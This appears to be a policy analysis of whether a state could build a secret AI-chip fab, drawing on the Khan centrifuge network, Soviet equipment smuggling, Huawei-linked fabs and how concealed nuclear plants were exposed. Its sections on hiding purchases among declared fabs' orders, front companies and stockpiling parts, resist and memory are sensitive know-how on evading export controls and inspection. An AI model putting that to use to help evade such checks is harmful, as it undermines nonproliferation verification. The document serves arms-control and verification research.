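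Home-grown programmes were also much harder to detect. The Soviet Union opened its first large centrifuge plant in 1957, and the United States learned about it only after the Soviet collapse, 34 years later. China began work on centrifuges in 1961. In the 1970s, an informant told American intelligence that China had made weapons-grade uranium with them, but analysts could not confirm this and kept saying there was no credible evidence of a plant. Kemp concludes that Khan slowed his customers down with incomplete and difficult designs and led intelligence services to them.

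*Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* (2003), a presentation from the Institute for Science and International Security, states that Pakistan, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges on their own and depended on foreign purchases. Kemp replies that Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and Libya all had centrifuge programmes before they received outside help. He thinks Pakistan and Iran, at least, would almost certainly have succeeded without it, though nobody can test this because both countries received help.

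A study from the early 1960s by Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, offers a way to reconcile the two positions. The company judged that even a fairly undeveloped country could build a small secret centrifuge plant, but would need foreign help to do so quickly, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*. Kemp partly agrees. As Jenkins points out, he accepts that export controls force states to solve more problems themselves and make high-performance machines harder to build.

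Kemp's history is better evidence about industrial countries than about others. His list includes Germany, Japan, France, Sweden and Italy, which had plenty of engineers and no need to hide from foreign suppliers. What counts as independent is also not always clear. He uses Britain as an example of how fast a small team can work, but writes that the United States transferred centrifuge technology to Britain in 1960. Turning a production-ready design into a working plant with thousands of machines also takes further work, although Kemp regards this stage as technically easier.

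Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that a state must know how to run a research and development programme, and that Libya and possibly Iraq did not. Such states most need to buy from abroad but are least able to use what they buy, and much of what Libya bought barely left its packing crates.

Governments that wanted centrifuges and had strong reasons for secrecy still bought parts from abroad, perhaps because they needed them or perhaps only because they were in a hurry. Monitoring purchases works best against a state that is impatient or short of engineers. The network's exposure is little evidence of how well monitoring would work against a patient state with a good engineering industry.

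### What made centrifuge parts easy to buy

Whether another technology could pass through a network like Khan's depends mainly on four features.

Any competent machine shop could make many of the parts, so losing one supplier was a minor setback. After dropping his plan to use Turkey, Tahir turned to a Malaysian company that had never made a centrifuge part. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) shows that the network also obtained aluminium for parts made in Switzerland. By contrast, if only one company in the world makes a machine, investigators can watch that company, and a buyer it refuses can't get the machine elsewhere.

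Malaysia's nuclear experts could not recognise the seized centrifuge parts from photographs. A customs officer is even less likely to recognise such parts, unless he already knows from intelligence which container to open. Rotors are easier to recognise than casings or flanges, and export controls cover finished rotors. A technology would be much easier to police if most of its parts had no other use.

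Centrifuge parts take up little space. Five ordinary shipping containers held casings for about 2,200 centrifuges, along with eight other types of part. Those containers could travel on any cargo ship, whereas a single EUV scanner fills about 40 containers. Workshops in different countries can also make a centrifuge's small parts separately, and the buyer can assemble them in its own country.

After the sale, Khan had to replace some goods because their quality was so poor, and Libya's technicians needed training abroad. A centrifuge buyer needs the most help at the beginning, while its engineers learn to build the machines and run them as a cascade. Iran later designed new models without Khan. A buyer who needed the manufacturer's engineers and spare parts every month would have to keep the secret channel open for as long as the plant ran, and each visit or delivery would risk discovery.

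## Whether chipmaking tools can be bought and maintained in secret

The closest equivalent to the Khan network in chipmaking was the Soviet Union's network for acquiring Western equipment. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through a body called COCOM. Soviet buyers still acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment between the early 1970s and the early 1980s, according to the US Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). Export controls covered only some of those machines.

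### How the Soviet bloc bought its machines

Soviet intelligence officers mostly looked for a single example of each machine, which engineers could study or copy. One such machine was a memory-chip tester made by the American company Fairchild. Copying its design saved Soviet engineers several hundred man-years of work.

A separate programme bought machines in bulk for production lines. In one year in the early 1970s, it illegally obtained 30 machines for growing silicon crystals, 99 furnaces, 10 machines for aligning masks with wafers, and three chip testers. It relied on Western traders paid a fee or commission. They set up front companies, falsified export licences and arranged shipping, and some installed and serviced the machines.

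Richard Mueller, a West German trader, at one time had more than 75 companies in six countries. Between 1978 and 1983, he delivered computers and chipmaking equipment worth at least tens of millions of dollars. In late 1983, he used companies in South Africa and West Germany to try to send the Soviet Union seven American computers useful for designing chips. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment.

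Western governments caught other suppliers too. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets, Cubans Got Advanced U.S. Technology*, Piher, a Barcelona company, agreed to pay a $1 million criminal fine for illegal exports between 1979 and 1982, in a case that involved chipmaking equipment. By 1985, American officials had identified more than 300 companies in over 30 countries in this trade, and they suspected there were many more. But they admitted they had only recently learned its full extent, and by then the machines were in Soviet factories. By public accounts, much of what they knew came from a KGB officer who gave documents to French intelligence in the early 1980s.

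### Why the machines did not close the gap

The Department of Defense said the West's lead in microelectronics shrank from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985, mainly because of this equipment. The department wanted tighter controls, so it had a reason to emphasise the damage. Even by its figures, the Soviet Union had still not caught up.

The department blamed weak incentives, rigid bureaucracy, excessive secrecy and isolation from the West. Soviet scientists were good at basic research, but their factories struggled to mass-produce new devices. The department also expected copying to become harder, because engineers copying a more complex chip would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and then master the process that made it. Maintenance may have been another weakness. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* lists poor installation support and delayed maintenance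 among the problems with Soviet computers, and gives similar reasons for the lag in microelectronics.

Soviet fabs also continued to depend on foreign materials. Before 1980, the Soviet Union legally bought hundreds of tons of purified silicon for chips. When Western governments restricted the sales, it turned to smuggling. It also imported as many as 100 million finished chips a year through trading companies, which suggests its own fabs could not meet its needs.

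The Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, set up a science and technology section in 1971, modelled on the KGB's (Macrakis 2009, *Science and the Stasi*). The section saved East Germany a great deal of money on research. Alexander Schalck-Golodkowski, a foreign trade official, supplied the Western currency for expensive technology (Macrakis 2008, *The Computer Fiasco*).

*The Seductions of Snooping* (Gudrais, 2008) reports Macrakis's conclusion that East Germany's spying was mostly futile as a way to overtake the West, and that the country should have invested in innovation. *Out of Sight* (2008), a study of one of the Stasi's most capable industrial spies, also challenges the agency's reputation for success. By public accounts, a 256-kilobit memory chip cost East Germany more than 500 marks to make in the late 1980s, when the world price was about 5 West German marks.

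East Germany's industrial espionage did have some economic benefit. Using Stasi records, the economist Albrecht Glitz and a co-author estimate that without it, the productivity gap with West Germany would have been 6.3 percentage points larger at the end of the Cold War. The benefit came mainly from a small number of high-quality pieces of information.

A secret fab doesn't have to be competitive, though. A state that cannot buy AI chips openly might be willing to pay a hundred times the market price and to be several years behind. TSMC began mass production at 5 nm in 2020, so a fab four to six years behind it today could be making chips like the H100. The Soviet Union mainly wanted chips for its latest weapons, and it used its Western equipment to make them. That is a worrying precedent for anyone who relies on export controls to prevent a secret fab.

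### Who sells the machines now

The Soviet Union could buy from many suppliers, and its traders needed only one that was careless or dishonest. The industry is now much more concentrated. Five companies sell 80 to 85 per cent of the world's chipmaking equipment, according to the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. ASML alone has about 83 per cent of the lithography market. Concentration varies a lot between types of machine.

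| Equipment | Main suppliers | Options for a buyer they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | none on the open market |
| Advanced DUV lithography | ASML, Nikon | used machines |
| Etching | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | Chinese suppliers such as AMEC and Naura, used machines |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Chinese suppliers such as Naura, used machines |
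| Metrology (measurement) and inspection | KLA, Applied Materials | used machines, a few small Chinese suppliers |

An attempt to buy an EUV scanner in secret is unlikely to succeed. ASML has sold only a few hundred, to fewer than ten companies, and its own engineers install each one over several months. ASML also depends on a single German supplier, Carl Zeiss SMT, for the optics. In 2019, the US government worked with the Dutch government to keep EUV scanners out of China, and that policy has held.

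A country with declared EUV fabs, such as the United States or South Korea, could try to move a scanner from one of them to a secret site. Inspectors who knew the serial number and location of every scanner would notice it was missing, and so would the ASML staff who maintained it.

A buyer refused etching or deposition tools by one supplier can try several others. A fab needs many more of these tools than scanners, and the same models are useful for both old and new processes.

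### Legal sales to China

Most of the advanced equipment in Chinese fabs got there legally. The House Select Committee asked the five largest toolmakers for their sales data and published its findings in *Selling the Forges of the Future* in October 2025. Chinese customers spent $38 billion on the five companies' products and services in 2024, which was 66 per cent more than in 2022 and made up 39 per cent of the companies' total revenue.

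Five Chinese chipmakers that are now on US government lists were among each toolmaker's top 30 Chinese customers. They included SMIC and three companies that the committee describes as part of a "clandestine" network of fabs working for Huawei. The United States did not list those three until December 2024, so they were not yet on the lists for most of the period. The network could run its fabs and buy tools openly as long as it hid their connection to Huawei.

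The committee did not look for illegal activity or claim that any of the toolmakers had broken American, Dutch or Japanese law. Some of the lists it used restrict investment or identify links to China's military, but do not ban equipment sales. Many of the machines also require a licence only if the customer is on a particular list, so other companies in China can buy them without one. The committee regards this as a serious gap in the law and wants controls that cover the whole country.

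In April 2026 the House Select Committee reported in *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* that China's share of ASML's DUV sales had risen from 26 per cent in 2022 to 70 per cent in 2024. It also said it is hard for American officials to trace a machine after delivery. They need permission from the Chinese authorities to visit a site, which can take weeks or months, and Chinese security staff escort them on the visit.

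The committee gave the example of Huali, a Shanghai chipmaker that is preparing a 7 nm production line, according to Reuters. The United States had not put the fab on its main export-control list, the Entity List. The committee warned that the fab may already have every machine it needs by the time governments agree to restrict it.

A pilot fab would need only a small share of the chipmaking tools China buys. Between 2016 and 2020, SMIC bought 180 machines from Applied Materials for about $1.4 billion, or nearly $8 million each, according to US export-control records. At that price, the roughly 200 machines for a pilot line would cost about $1.6 billion, excluding an EUV scanner. That is about 4 per cent of what Chinese customers paid the five toolmakers in 2024. A Chinese company could therefore order the machines for a declared fab and later move some of them to a secret one, without smuggling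 any across a border.

During the Cold War, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, distinguished espionage from diversion, the illegal shipment of unclassified goods to unapproved users. They noted that diversion can happen at any stage of an export, including after delivery. To detect diversion after delivery, inspectors have to check the machines at the customer's site. The House committee recommends that toolmakers fit location trackers to their machines, which would help as long as nobody removed the trackers or made them report a false location.

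### Applied Materials and SMIC

One recent and unusually well-documented violation involved Applied Materials, an American toolmaker. The company makes ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into a wafer to change how it conducts electricity. In September 2020, the US government told Applied Materials that it needed a licence to send such equipment to SMIC, and in December the government added SMIC to the Entity List.

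The company was already planning to move part of its production. Its factory in Massachusetts would partly build each machine's main modules and send them, with the remaining parts, to a subsidiary in South Korea. The subsidiary would finish and test them, then ship them to SMIC. The day after the government's letter arrived, a manager told staff to go "into hyper drive" on the Korean plan.

Applied Materials sent SMIC the main modules of 54 ion implanters without a licence between 23 March 2021 and 3 June 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026). The modules were worth about $118 million. The bureau, which enforces US export controls, also counted two attempted shipments, which brought the total to 56 violations and $126 million.

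The Bureau of Industry and Security fined Applied Materials $252 million, the legal maximum, and required it to audit its export compliance. According to the law firm Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty Export Violations Involving SMIC*, the company had believed that assembling the machines in Korea took them outside American rules. It was also applying for licences to ship directly from Massachusetts at the time. The company said the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their own investigations without taking action, according to TrendForce, citing Reuters.

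This case was very different from Khan's business, because Applied Materials knew exactly who its customer was and nobody hid the fabs. But it shows how much evidence a large toolmaker keeps. Investigators could reconstruct the model, value and destination of each shipment, and quote the emails in which managers planned the arrangement. Inspectors with regular access to those records could probably have found the shipments within months. The penalty came more than three years after the last shipment, and SMIC had the equipment in the meantime.

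### What a fab needs after installation

A centrifuge hall needs little from outside once it is running, whereas a fab needs a steady supply of parts, materials and expertise. This dependence helps inspectors less if the state can stockpile what it needs, make it at home, or order it through a legal fab.

Toolmakers send engineers to install, repair and calibrate their machines. Any foreign engineer who visited a secret fab could reveal it. A state with legal fabs could avoid this risk by training its own staff there, on the same machines. US rules bar Americans from servicing equipment at restricted advanced fabs in China without a licence. The Netherlands and Japan also have some restrictions, but they are looser.

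After the American rules took effect in October 2022, US toolmakers withdrew staff from several Chinese fabs, according to press reports, but SMIC was still making 7 nm chips for Huawei in 2023. A December 2025 Financial Times article, cited in the April 2026 report, found that Chinese fabs were improving older ASML DUV scanners with second-hand parts and engineers from other companies. Those upgrades helped them keep making 7 nm chips. A country with a large chip industry therefore seems able to run DUV scanners without the manufacturer's engineers. No one has shown that this is possible for EUV, where even experienced customers rely heavily on ASML.

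A busy fab orders spare parts all the time, because plasma wears away the inside of its etching machines and the lasers and mirrors in its scanners degrade with use. A small secret fab making 1,000 wafers a month would order fewer. At the figures used earlier for TSMC's 5 nm process, an EUV scanner could print that many wafers in about 90 hours, so the parts that wear out with use would last several times longer than in a commercial fab. A state could buy several years' worth before an agreement began.

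A country stockpiling spare parts for a secret fab would have to guess which parts would fail on dozens of types of machine. Seals and electronics also age whether or not the machine is running. Legal fabs need the same parts for their DUV, etching and deposition machines, and could order extra for the secret fab. Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting extra orders of EUV parts, because they could compare ASML's deliveries with the number of scanners in each declared fab.

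A chipmaking tool's control software may need updates or licence keys from the manufacturer. A secret fab could keep its tools offline and go without updates, but it would lose the manufacturer's help in diagnosing faults. According to press reports, ASML can disable its EUV scanners remotely, though presumably not if they are offline.

Chip designers also need specialised software, most of which comes from three Western companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. The House committee notes that Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for illegally exporting design software to a Chinese military university through front companies. Software is easy to copy and can be sent without a physical shipment for customs to inspect, so tracking it is a poor way to find a fab.

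Photoresist is harder to stockpile than spare parts because it spoils. Manufacturers typically guarantee it for six months to a year, so a secret fab would need new deliveries for as long as it ran. Japanese companies make nearly all EUV photoresist.

A secret fab would need little EUV resist. If each layer on a wafer takes 2 to 3 millilitres, a fab that makes 1,000 wafers a month with 14 EUV layers each needs only 28 to 42 litres a month, which would fit in a car. A legal fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month would use about 20 times as much, so it could order an extra 5 per cent for the secret fab without attracting much attention. To detect this, inspectors would have to measure how much resist the legal fab actually used on each wafer.

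Local production may solve the problem for DUV. *Selling the Forges of the Future* reports that Cornerstone, a company in the same group as the Chinese toolmaker SiCarrier, started making photoresist and other chipmaking chemicals in 2022, but it does not establish how good these chemicals are.

**Masks.** A leading-edge chip needs a set of several dozen masks, but a fab can use one set for many thousands of wafers. A state that makes a single design therefore only has to buy or make one set, plus replacements. A mask is about 15 centimetres square, so a courier could carry it in a case. Inspectors would do better to track the machines that write advanced masks, because only a few companies make them. A state with a legal mask shop could use it to make a secret set, and inspectors would have to examine the patterns to find out.

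Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in large quantities, so inspectors could track it from their factories. Unlike photoresist, HBM doesn't spoil, and half a million stacks, enough for 100,000 H100s, would fit in a lorry. A fab with a stockpile can therefore go for years without new shipments that inspectors could track.

Huawei's stockpile shows the value and limits of this approach. One analysis in the October 2025 report estimates that Huawei could make 800,000 of its Ascend 910C AI chips in 2025 using stored memory, but only about 300,000 in 2026 if memory remained scarce. Other estimates for 2025, including the US government's, are 200,000 to 250,000 chips, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

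Chinese production may eventually replace the stockpile. The April 2026 report cites an estimate that China will make enough HBM in 2026 for 275,000 of the Ascend chips, but also says that China's main memory company has not reached mass production. If each chip uses eight stacks, that would be 2.2 million stacks. A secret programme that needed half a million would have to take nearly a quarter of them, and inspectors at the memory factory should notice that.

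### How far the Khan precedent applies

Losing a supplier was a minor setback for Khan's network, but if ASML refuses to sell a buyer an EUV scanner, the buyer has to steal one or develop its own. For most other machines, a refused buyer can turn to a few other suppliers, though far fewer than Khan had. Inspectors could realistically station staff at all the main suppliers.

A modern chipmaking machine is much easier to recognise than a centrifuge casing, and its manufacturer usually knows the customer and the installation site. But thousands of legal production lines use the same machines, so recognising one does not reveal what the buyer intends to do with it. The toolmakers that sold to Huawei's network knew what they were selling and which companies were paying, but not who would benefit from the chips.

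An EUV scanner is much harder to move than a shipment of centrifuge parts, and it needs a specially prepared building. Other chipmaking machines are easier to transport. Applied Materials shipped its implanters as modules in several boxes, and the Soviet programme moved dozens of machines. Photoresist, masks and high-bandwidth memory are even smaller.

The biggest difference is probably the need for help after the sale. A. Q. Khan's centrifuge customers needed less help over time, but an advanced fab depends on its suppliers for as long as it runs, which gives inspectors many more chances to catch a mistake. This dependence would probably expose a secret fab early in a country with no chip industry, such as Libya in the 1990s, because every engineer, part and bottle of photoresist would have to come from abroad, with no legal fab to explain the orders.

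China could hide most purchases for a secret fab among the orders for its legal fabs. It already has the engineers, many of the suppliers and a large stock of DUV machines, and it could obtain spare parts and materials for a secret DUV line without any foreign company noticing a new customer. Inspectors would have to check the legal fabs' accounts for missing machines and materials. Monitoring foreign suppliers would still be a strong check on a secret EUV line, because China has no legal EUV fab whose orders could hide the purchases.

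## How concealed plants came to light

Informants, intelligence agencies or the state itself revealed the best-known secret enrichment plants. Routine inspections discovered none of them, and satellite images and samples mostly helped to confirm what the sites were. Swipe samples from Kalaye proved that Iran had tested centrifuges with uranium there, but inspectors already suspected the workshop. In the known chip cases, by contrast, the companies built their fabs in full view and hid who was behind them.

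| Site | What was secret | Who exposed it | Main clue | What inspectors or regulators had missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment plants, 1991 | the whole programme | a defector, then UN inspectors | his account, then equipment on lorries | undeclared buildings, some at a site they visited regularly |
| Natanz, 2002 | the purpose of a large building site | an exile group or US intelligence | disputed | a plant that Iran had not declared |
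| Fordow, 2009 | a plant inside a mountain | Western intelligence agencies | not public | a site outside their routine visits |
| Yongbyon hall, 2010 | new machines in an old building | North Korea | a guided tour | everything after their expulsion in 2009 |
| Kangson, 2018 | the purpose of a visible hall | US intelligence, then independent researchers | intelligence leads and satellite images | a site they had never visited |
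| Huawei-linked fabs, 2023–2025 | the owner and main customer | a trade association, analysts and journalists | company ties, insiders and satellite images | companies that were not yet on US control lists |

### Iraq, 1991

Before the Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, about twice a year to check declared reactor fuel. By public accounts, Iraqi scientists were developing uranium enrichment in buildings there that the inspectors did not enter. Iraq was also building a large enrichment plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad.

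The plant at Tarmiya used calutrons rather than centrifuges. A calutron sends a beam of uranium ions through a magnetic field, where the lighter isotope follows a tighter curve. The United States had enriched uranium this way during the Second World War and then given it up as wasteful, so few analysts were looking for it.

Intelligence agencies did little better than the inspectors. The coalition had two nuclear sites on its target list when the air war began in January 1991, and UN inspectors later found more than twenty. An IAEA publication from 1983, which Baker quotes, described it as "probable" that intelligence services would detect any significant undeclared plant in another state, but Iraq was already working on calutrons by then.

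After the war, an Iraqi engineer defected and described the programme to American officials. In June 1991, inspectors acting on American intelligence tried to enter a military site near Fallujah. Iraqi guards kept them out, but the inspectors photographed a convoy of lorries taking calutron parts away as the guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the calutrons the following month.

Iraq had just lost a war, and the UN Security Council had given the inspectors far wider powers than the IAEA normally has, so the case is poor evidence of what inspectors could find under an agreement that a state joined voluntarily. Even with these wider powers, the inspectors in Iraq needed an informant to tell them what kind of machine to look for.

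### Natanz and Fordow

In August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, named two secret nuclear sites at a press conference in Washington. One was Natanz, which the group described as a fuel plant. That December, the Institute for Science and International Security published satellite images of Natanz and identified it as a probable centrifuge plant. IAEA inspectors first visited in February 2003.

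Baker finds it more convincing that American intelligence told the IAEA about Natanz before the exile group publicised it, although most histories credit the group with the discovery. He cites a 2006 article by the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz*. If so, the group publicised a site that governments already knew about, and may even have got the information from one of them. The group's mistake about the plant's purpose fits this account, although a real informant who had seen only part of the site could have made the same mistake. Intelligence agencies have not published the evidence that would settle the question.

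Fordow came to light seven years later, when Iran told the IAEA about it in a letter on 21 September 2009. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced it publicly. According to a Guardian report that Baker cites, Iran sent the letter only after it learned that Western intelligence had found the plant. Iran was formally the first to tell the inspectors, but it probably would have stayed silent if the plant had not been discovered.

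American officials said at the time that they had watched the site for several years. They had waited to disclose it because they wanted to be sure what it was for, and tunnels in a mountain could have had many uses. Satellites could show them the digging, but they probably needed other sources to learn its purpose.

The IAEA has since investigated other undeclared nuclear activities in Iran. Baker notes that the agency does not claim to have spotted any of the locations first, and that Western intelligence appears to have prompted at least some of the investigations.

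### The halls in North Korea

North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in April 2009. In November 2010, it invited a group of American experts to Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex, and showed them a hall that North Korean officials said held 2,000 centrifuges. The group included Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. The hall was in a building that inspectors knew from when it was used to make reactor fuel.

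North Korea hid its centrifuge plant at Yongbyon by putting it in a building that already had a known use. Yongbyon was probably the most closely watched site in the country. Satellite images showed that the building had a new roof, but outside analysts had not publicly identified the centrifuges underneath.

Hecker doubted that North Korea could have installed so many working centrifuges in about eighteen months without practice, and inferred that it had probably built an earlier plant elsewhere. The hall at Kangson, which researchers publicly identified in 2018, is the leading candidate. American intelligence had reportedly suspected Kangson for years before that.

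Baker lists the clues that analysts used for Kangson, which were the building's size, location, security and installations, and signs of heat, such as a roof that stays free of snow in winter. Each clue also fits some ordinary factories, so experts could reasonably disagree about the site. The strongest public evidence came in September 2024, when North Korean state media published photographs of the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, among rows of centrifuges. The IAEA judged the photographs consistent with the main building at Kangson.

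North Korea is still expanding its plants. In November 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said that a further extension to the original Yongbyon enrichment plant had been under construction since mid-September and was complete on the outside by late October (The Straits Times, *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility*, 2026). The specialist news service NK Pro had already reported the work in September (Zwirko, *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site*, 2026). Journalists with satellite images spotted this extension to a known plant within weeks.

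Finding a new plant somewhere else is much harder. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) also names Kangson and a third location, Kusong. In 2025, South Korea's unification minister said that the North was running four enrichment plants every day, but he gave no evidence that outsiders could check. The IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since 2009 and relies on satellite images and open sources.

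A government that wants other countries to fear its weapons has a reason to show off its centrifuges once it feels safe from attack. A government hiding a fab from treaty partners would have much less reason to invite visitors, but its chips might still reveal the fab. Analysts learned how advanced SMIC's 7 nm process was by taking apart devices on public sale. A state could avoid this by keeping the chips in its own data centres.

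### Iran's missing plant

Inspectors are looking for an enrichment plant that Iran has declared. Iran told the IAEA about the new plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day. The visit never took place because Israel began bombing on 13 June. In a confidential report of November 2026, the agency wrote that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that American and Israeli forces attacked.

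The IAEA also lost track of more than 400 kg of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the agency can no longer rule out that Iran has diverted some of it. By October 2026, the agency had referred Iran to the UN Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

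Pickaxe Mountain and the newer underground site that satellites photographed in November pose a similar problem. Grossi said in September 2026 that inspectors still did not know what was happening inside Pickaxe Mountain, according to Ynet's *IAEA detects new activity at Iran’s fortified Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (2026).

Iran blames the attacks for what inspectors don't know about its nuclear sites. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said that Iran would not accept being bombed while others demanded detailed information about its sites, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports a similar argument from Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, who also said that the agency had supervised all of Iran's nuclear facilities.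 That was not true of Natanz or Fordow while Iran was first building them, but the bombing did interrupt inspections of Iran's declared plants.

The United States has offered $20 million for details of Iran's nuclear facilities, equipment and staff, The National reports. Despite years of satellite coverage, American officials evidently still expect informants to know things that their other sources have missed.

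### How often intelligence agencies came first

Baker counts four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities: Iraq, Iran, North Korea and Syria. Intelligence tips mainly or wholly prompted the investigations in every state except Iraq, which was an exception because of the inspectors' special powers. The agency's routine procedures were not the main prompt in any of the four states.

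The count is of states rather than plants, and of the three tip-led cases, only Iran's involved known enrichment plants. In Syria, the main facility was a suspected reactor, and Western agencies told the IAEA about it only after Israel had bombed it. The North Korean investigation in the early 1990s concerned plutonium. By public accounts, the IAEA's own samples showed that North Korea's plutonium declaration was wrong, and American satellite images then showed inspectors where to look. Another analyst could reasonably give the inspectors more of the credit for that case.

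Baker also notes that nearly all of these investigations took place in states without an Additional Protocol in force, so they are a weak test of what inspectors can do with the wider access it provides. That access may not help much with finding a site, though. Baker quotes Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, who thinks that the protocol tends to work only when intelligence agencies or whistleblowers supply a lead, but that inspectors can then follow it up much more effectively than before.

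If this pattern held for chips, inspectors would need leads from governments with spies and satellites, or from people inside the programme, because touring declared fabs would not reveal a secret one.

### Fabs under other companies' names

In August 2023, Bloomberg reported a warning from the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, that Huawei was secretly building a network of chip fabs across China. Huawei had been on a US trade blacklist since 2019, so most suppliers needed a licence to sell to it. Business Today's *Huawei is building secret network for chips, trade group warns* reported that Huawei might be able to get American chipmaking equipment indirectly by putting the plants under other companies' names.

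The association said that Huawei had about $30 billion in support from the central government and from Shenzhen, where it is based. Mobile World Live reported that, according to the association, the network included at least two existing plants and at least three under construction. *Huawei accused of using affiliates to skirt US chip sanctions* mentions only one new plant, so press summaries of the warning disagree about the size of the network. According to Verdict, the association gave the warning in an in-person presentation.

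The association's members include Intel, Samsung, TSMC and ASML. Some compete with Chinese chipmakers, so they have a reason to want tighter enforcement. Others sell equipment and can see when an unfamiliar company starts placing large orders. The association therefore has both a stake in enforcement and access to evidence, much like the rival supplier that reportedly alerted Britain to Pakistan's purchases in 1978.

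SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm that favours tighter controls, traced more of the network in October 2024. It combined company ownership records with satellite images and found pairs of neighbouring plants with different legal status. Pengjin, which could legally import nearly all advanced equipment, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, an advanced-chip maker on the US Entity List. SemiAnalysis suspected that the two would share machines, but its images could not show that any had moved between the plants.

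SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. No one could hide purchases of that size from the sellers. A pilot line would cost roughly a fifth as much, by the estimate given earlier, and a buyer could spread the orders over several years. The exposure of Huawei's network therefore doesn't show that a much smaller one would attract attention.

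In May 2025, the Financial Times reported that Huawei was behind three plants in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen, including a production line for advanced chips. Its reporters spoke to people familiar with the project, visited the surrounding area and obtained satellite images, according to OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China*.

The images came from Planet Labs, a commercial satellite company, and showed that construction had begun in 2022, according to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*. The newspaper compared images from 2022 with others from April 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Building an 'AI Supply Chain' in Shenzhen with Equipment, Design, and Production*. Two of the plants formally belonged to other companies: SiCarrier, which makes chipmaking tools, and SwaySure, which makes memory chips. All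 three plants had the same distinctive design, which suggested a common builder. This is useful circumstantial evidence of common ownership, but neighbouring plants with different owners could have used the same architect.

TrendForce reports that SiCarrier came out of a Huawei laboratory and kept a low profile for several years. In March 2025, it appeared at a Shanghai trade fair with 13 types of chipmaking equipment, presumably because it wanted customers. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, described the company as previously unknown.

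It is still unclear whether Huawei controls the fabs connected with SiCarrier. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis says it believes Huawei owns and operates them and staffs them with its own employees. Huawei denies any affiliation with SiCarrier, according to The Next Web's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*. There is now much less controversy over whether Huawei has its own production lines. The same article says Huawei is testing a Chinese lithography machine on them.

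### Hiding a building, a purpose or an owner

Of these plants, Fordow came closest to being a hidden building, although its tunnel entrances were visible to satellites. At Yongbyon and Kangson, North Korea hid the purpose of buildings that were in plain view. Huawei's partners hid who would control their plants' output, but not the buildings themselves or, for the most part, the fact that they were chip plants.

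This makes the Shenzhen case weak evidence for either side of the argument about secret fabs. Optimists about detection can point out that outsiders identified several plants despite official secrecy and without any right to inspect them. But these were large plants in a major city, with foreign machines and thousands of potential witnesses, and no treaty required China to declare them. Pessimists can point out that key members of the network could still buy machines legally for more than a year after the warning, but that shows a failure to act on a suspicion rather than to detect a fab.

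Hiding a fab's owner would achieve little under an agreement that covered every fab in the country, because inspectors would have to monitor a SiCarrier fab just as they would a Huawei fab. A false owner would matter if the rules applied only to certain companies, or if a state claimed that a plant was outside the agreement because it made only memory or displays. In the second case, the state would be hiding the plant's purpose, as North Korea did.

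### Would the staff keep quiet?

The number of possible informants grows with the number of people who know about a plant. If each person has a chance p of revealing it in any one year, and N people know about it for T years, then

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × T)

A small centrifuge plant might employ 300 people and a pilot fab up to 1,000, according to the staffing estimates given earlier. The table shows the chance of a leak over five years. The values of p are illustrative because nobody knows the real ones.

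| Chance that one person leaks in a year | 300 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | 3% | 10% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 26% | 63% |
| 1 in 500 | 95% | over 99% |

A fab's larger workforce makes a leak more likely, but loyalty matters more. A fab with 1,000 very loyal or frightened employees is less likely to leak than a centrifuge plant with 300 ordinary ones. The formula also assumes that employees decide independently whether to talk. A purge, a pay dispute or a lost war could lead many of them to talk at once, and harsh punishment of one person could silence them all.

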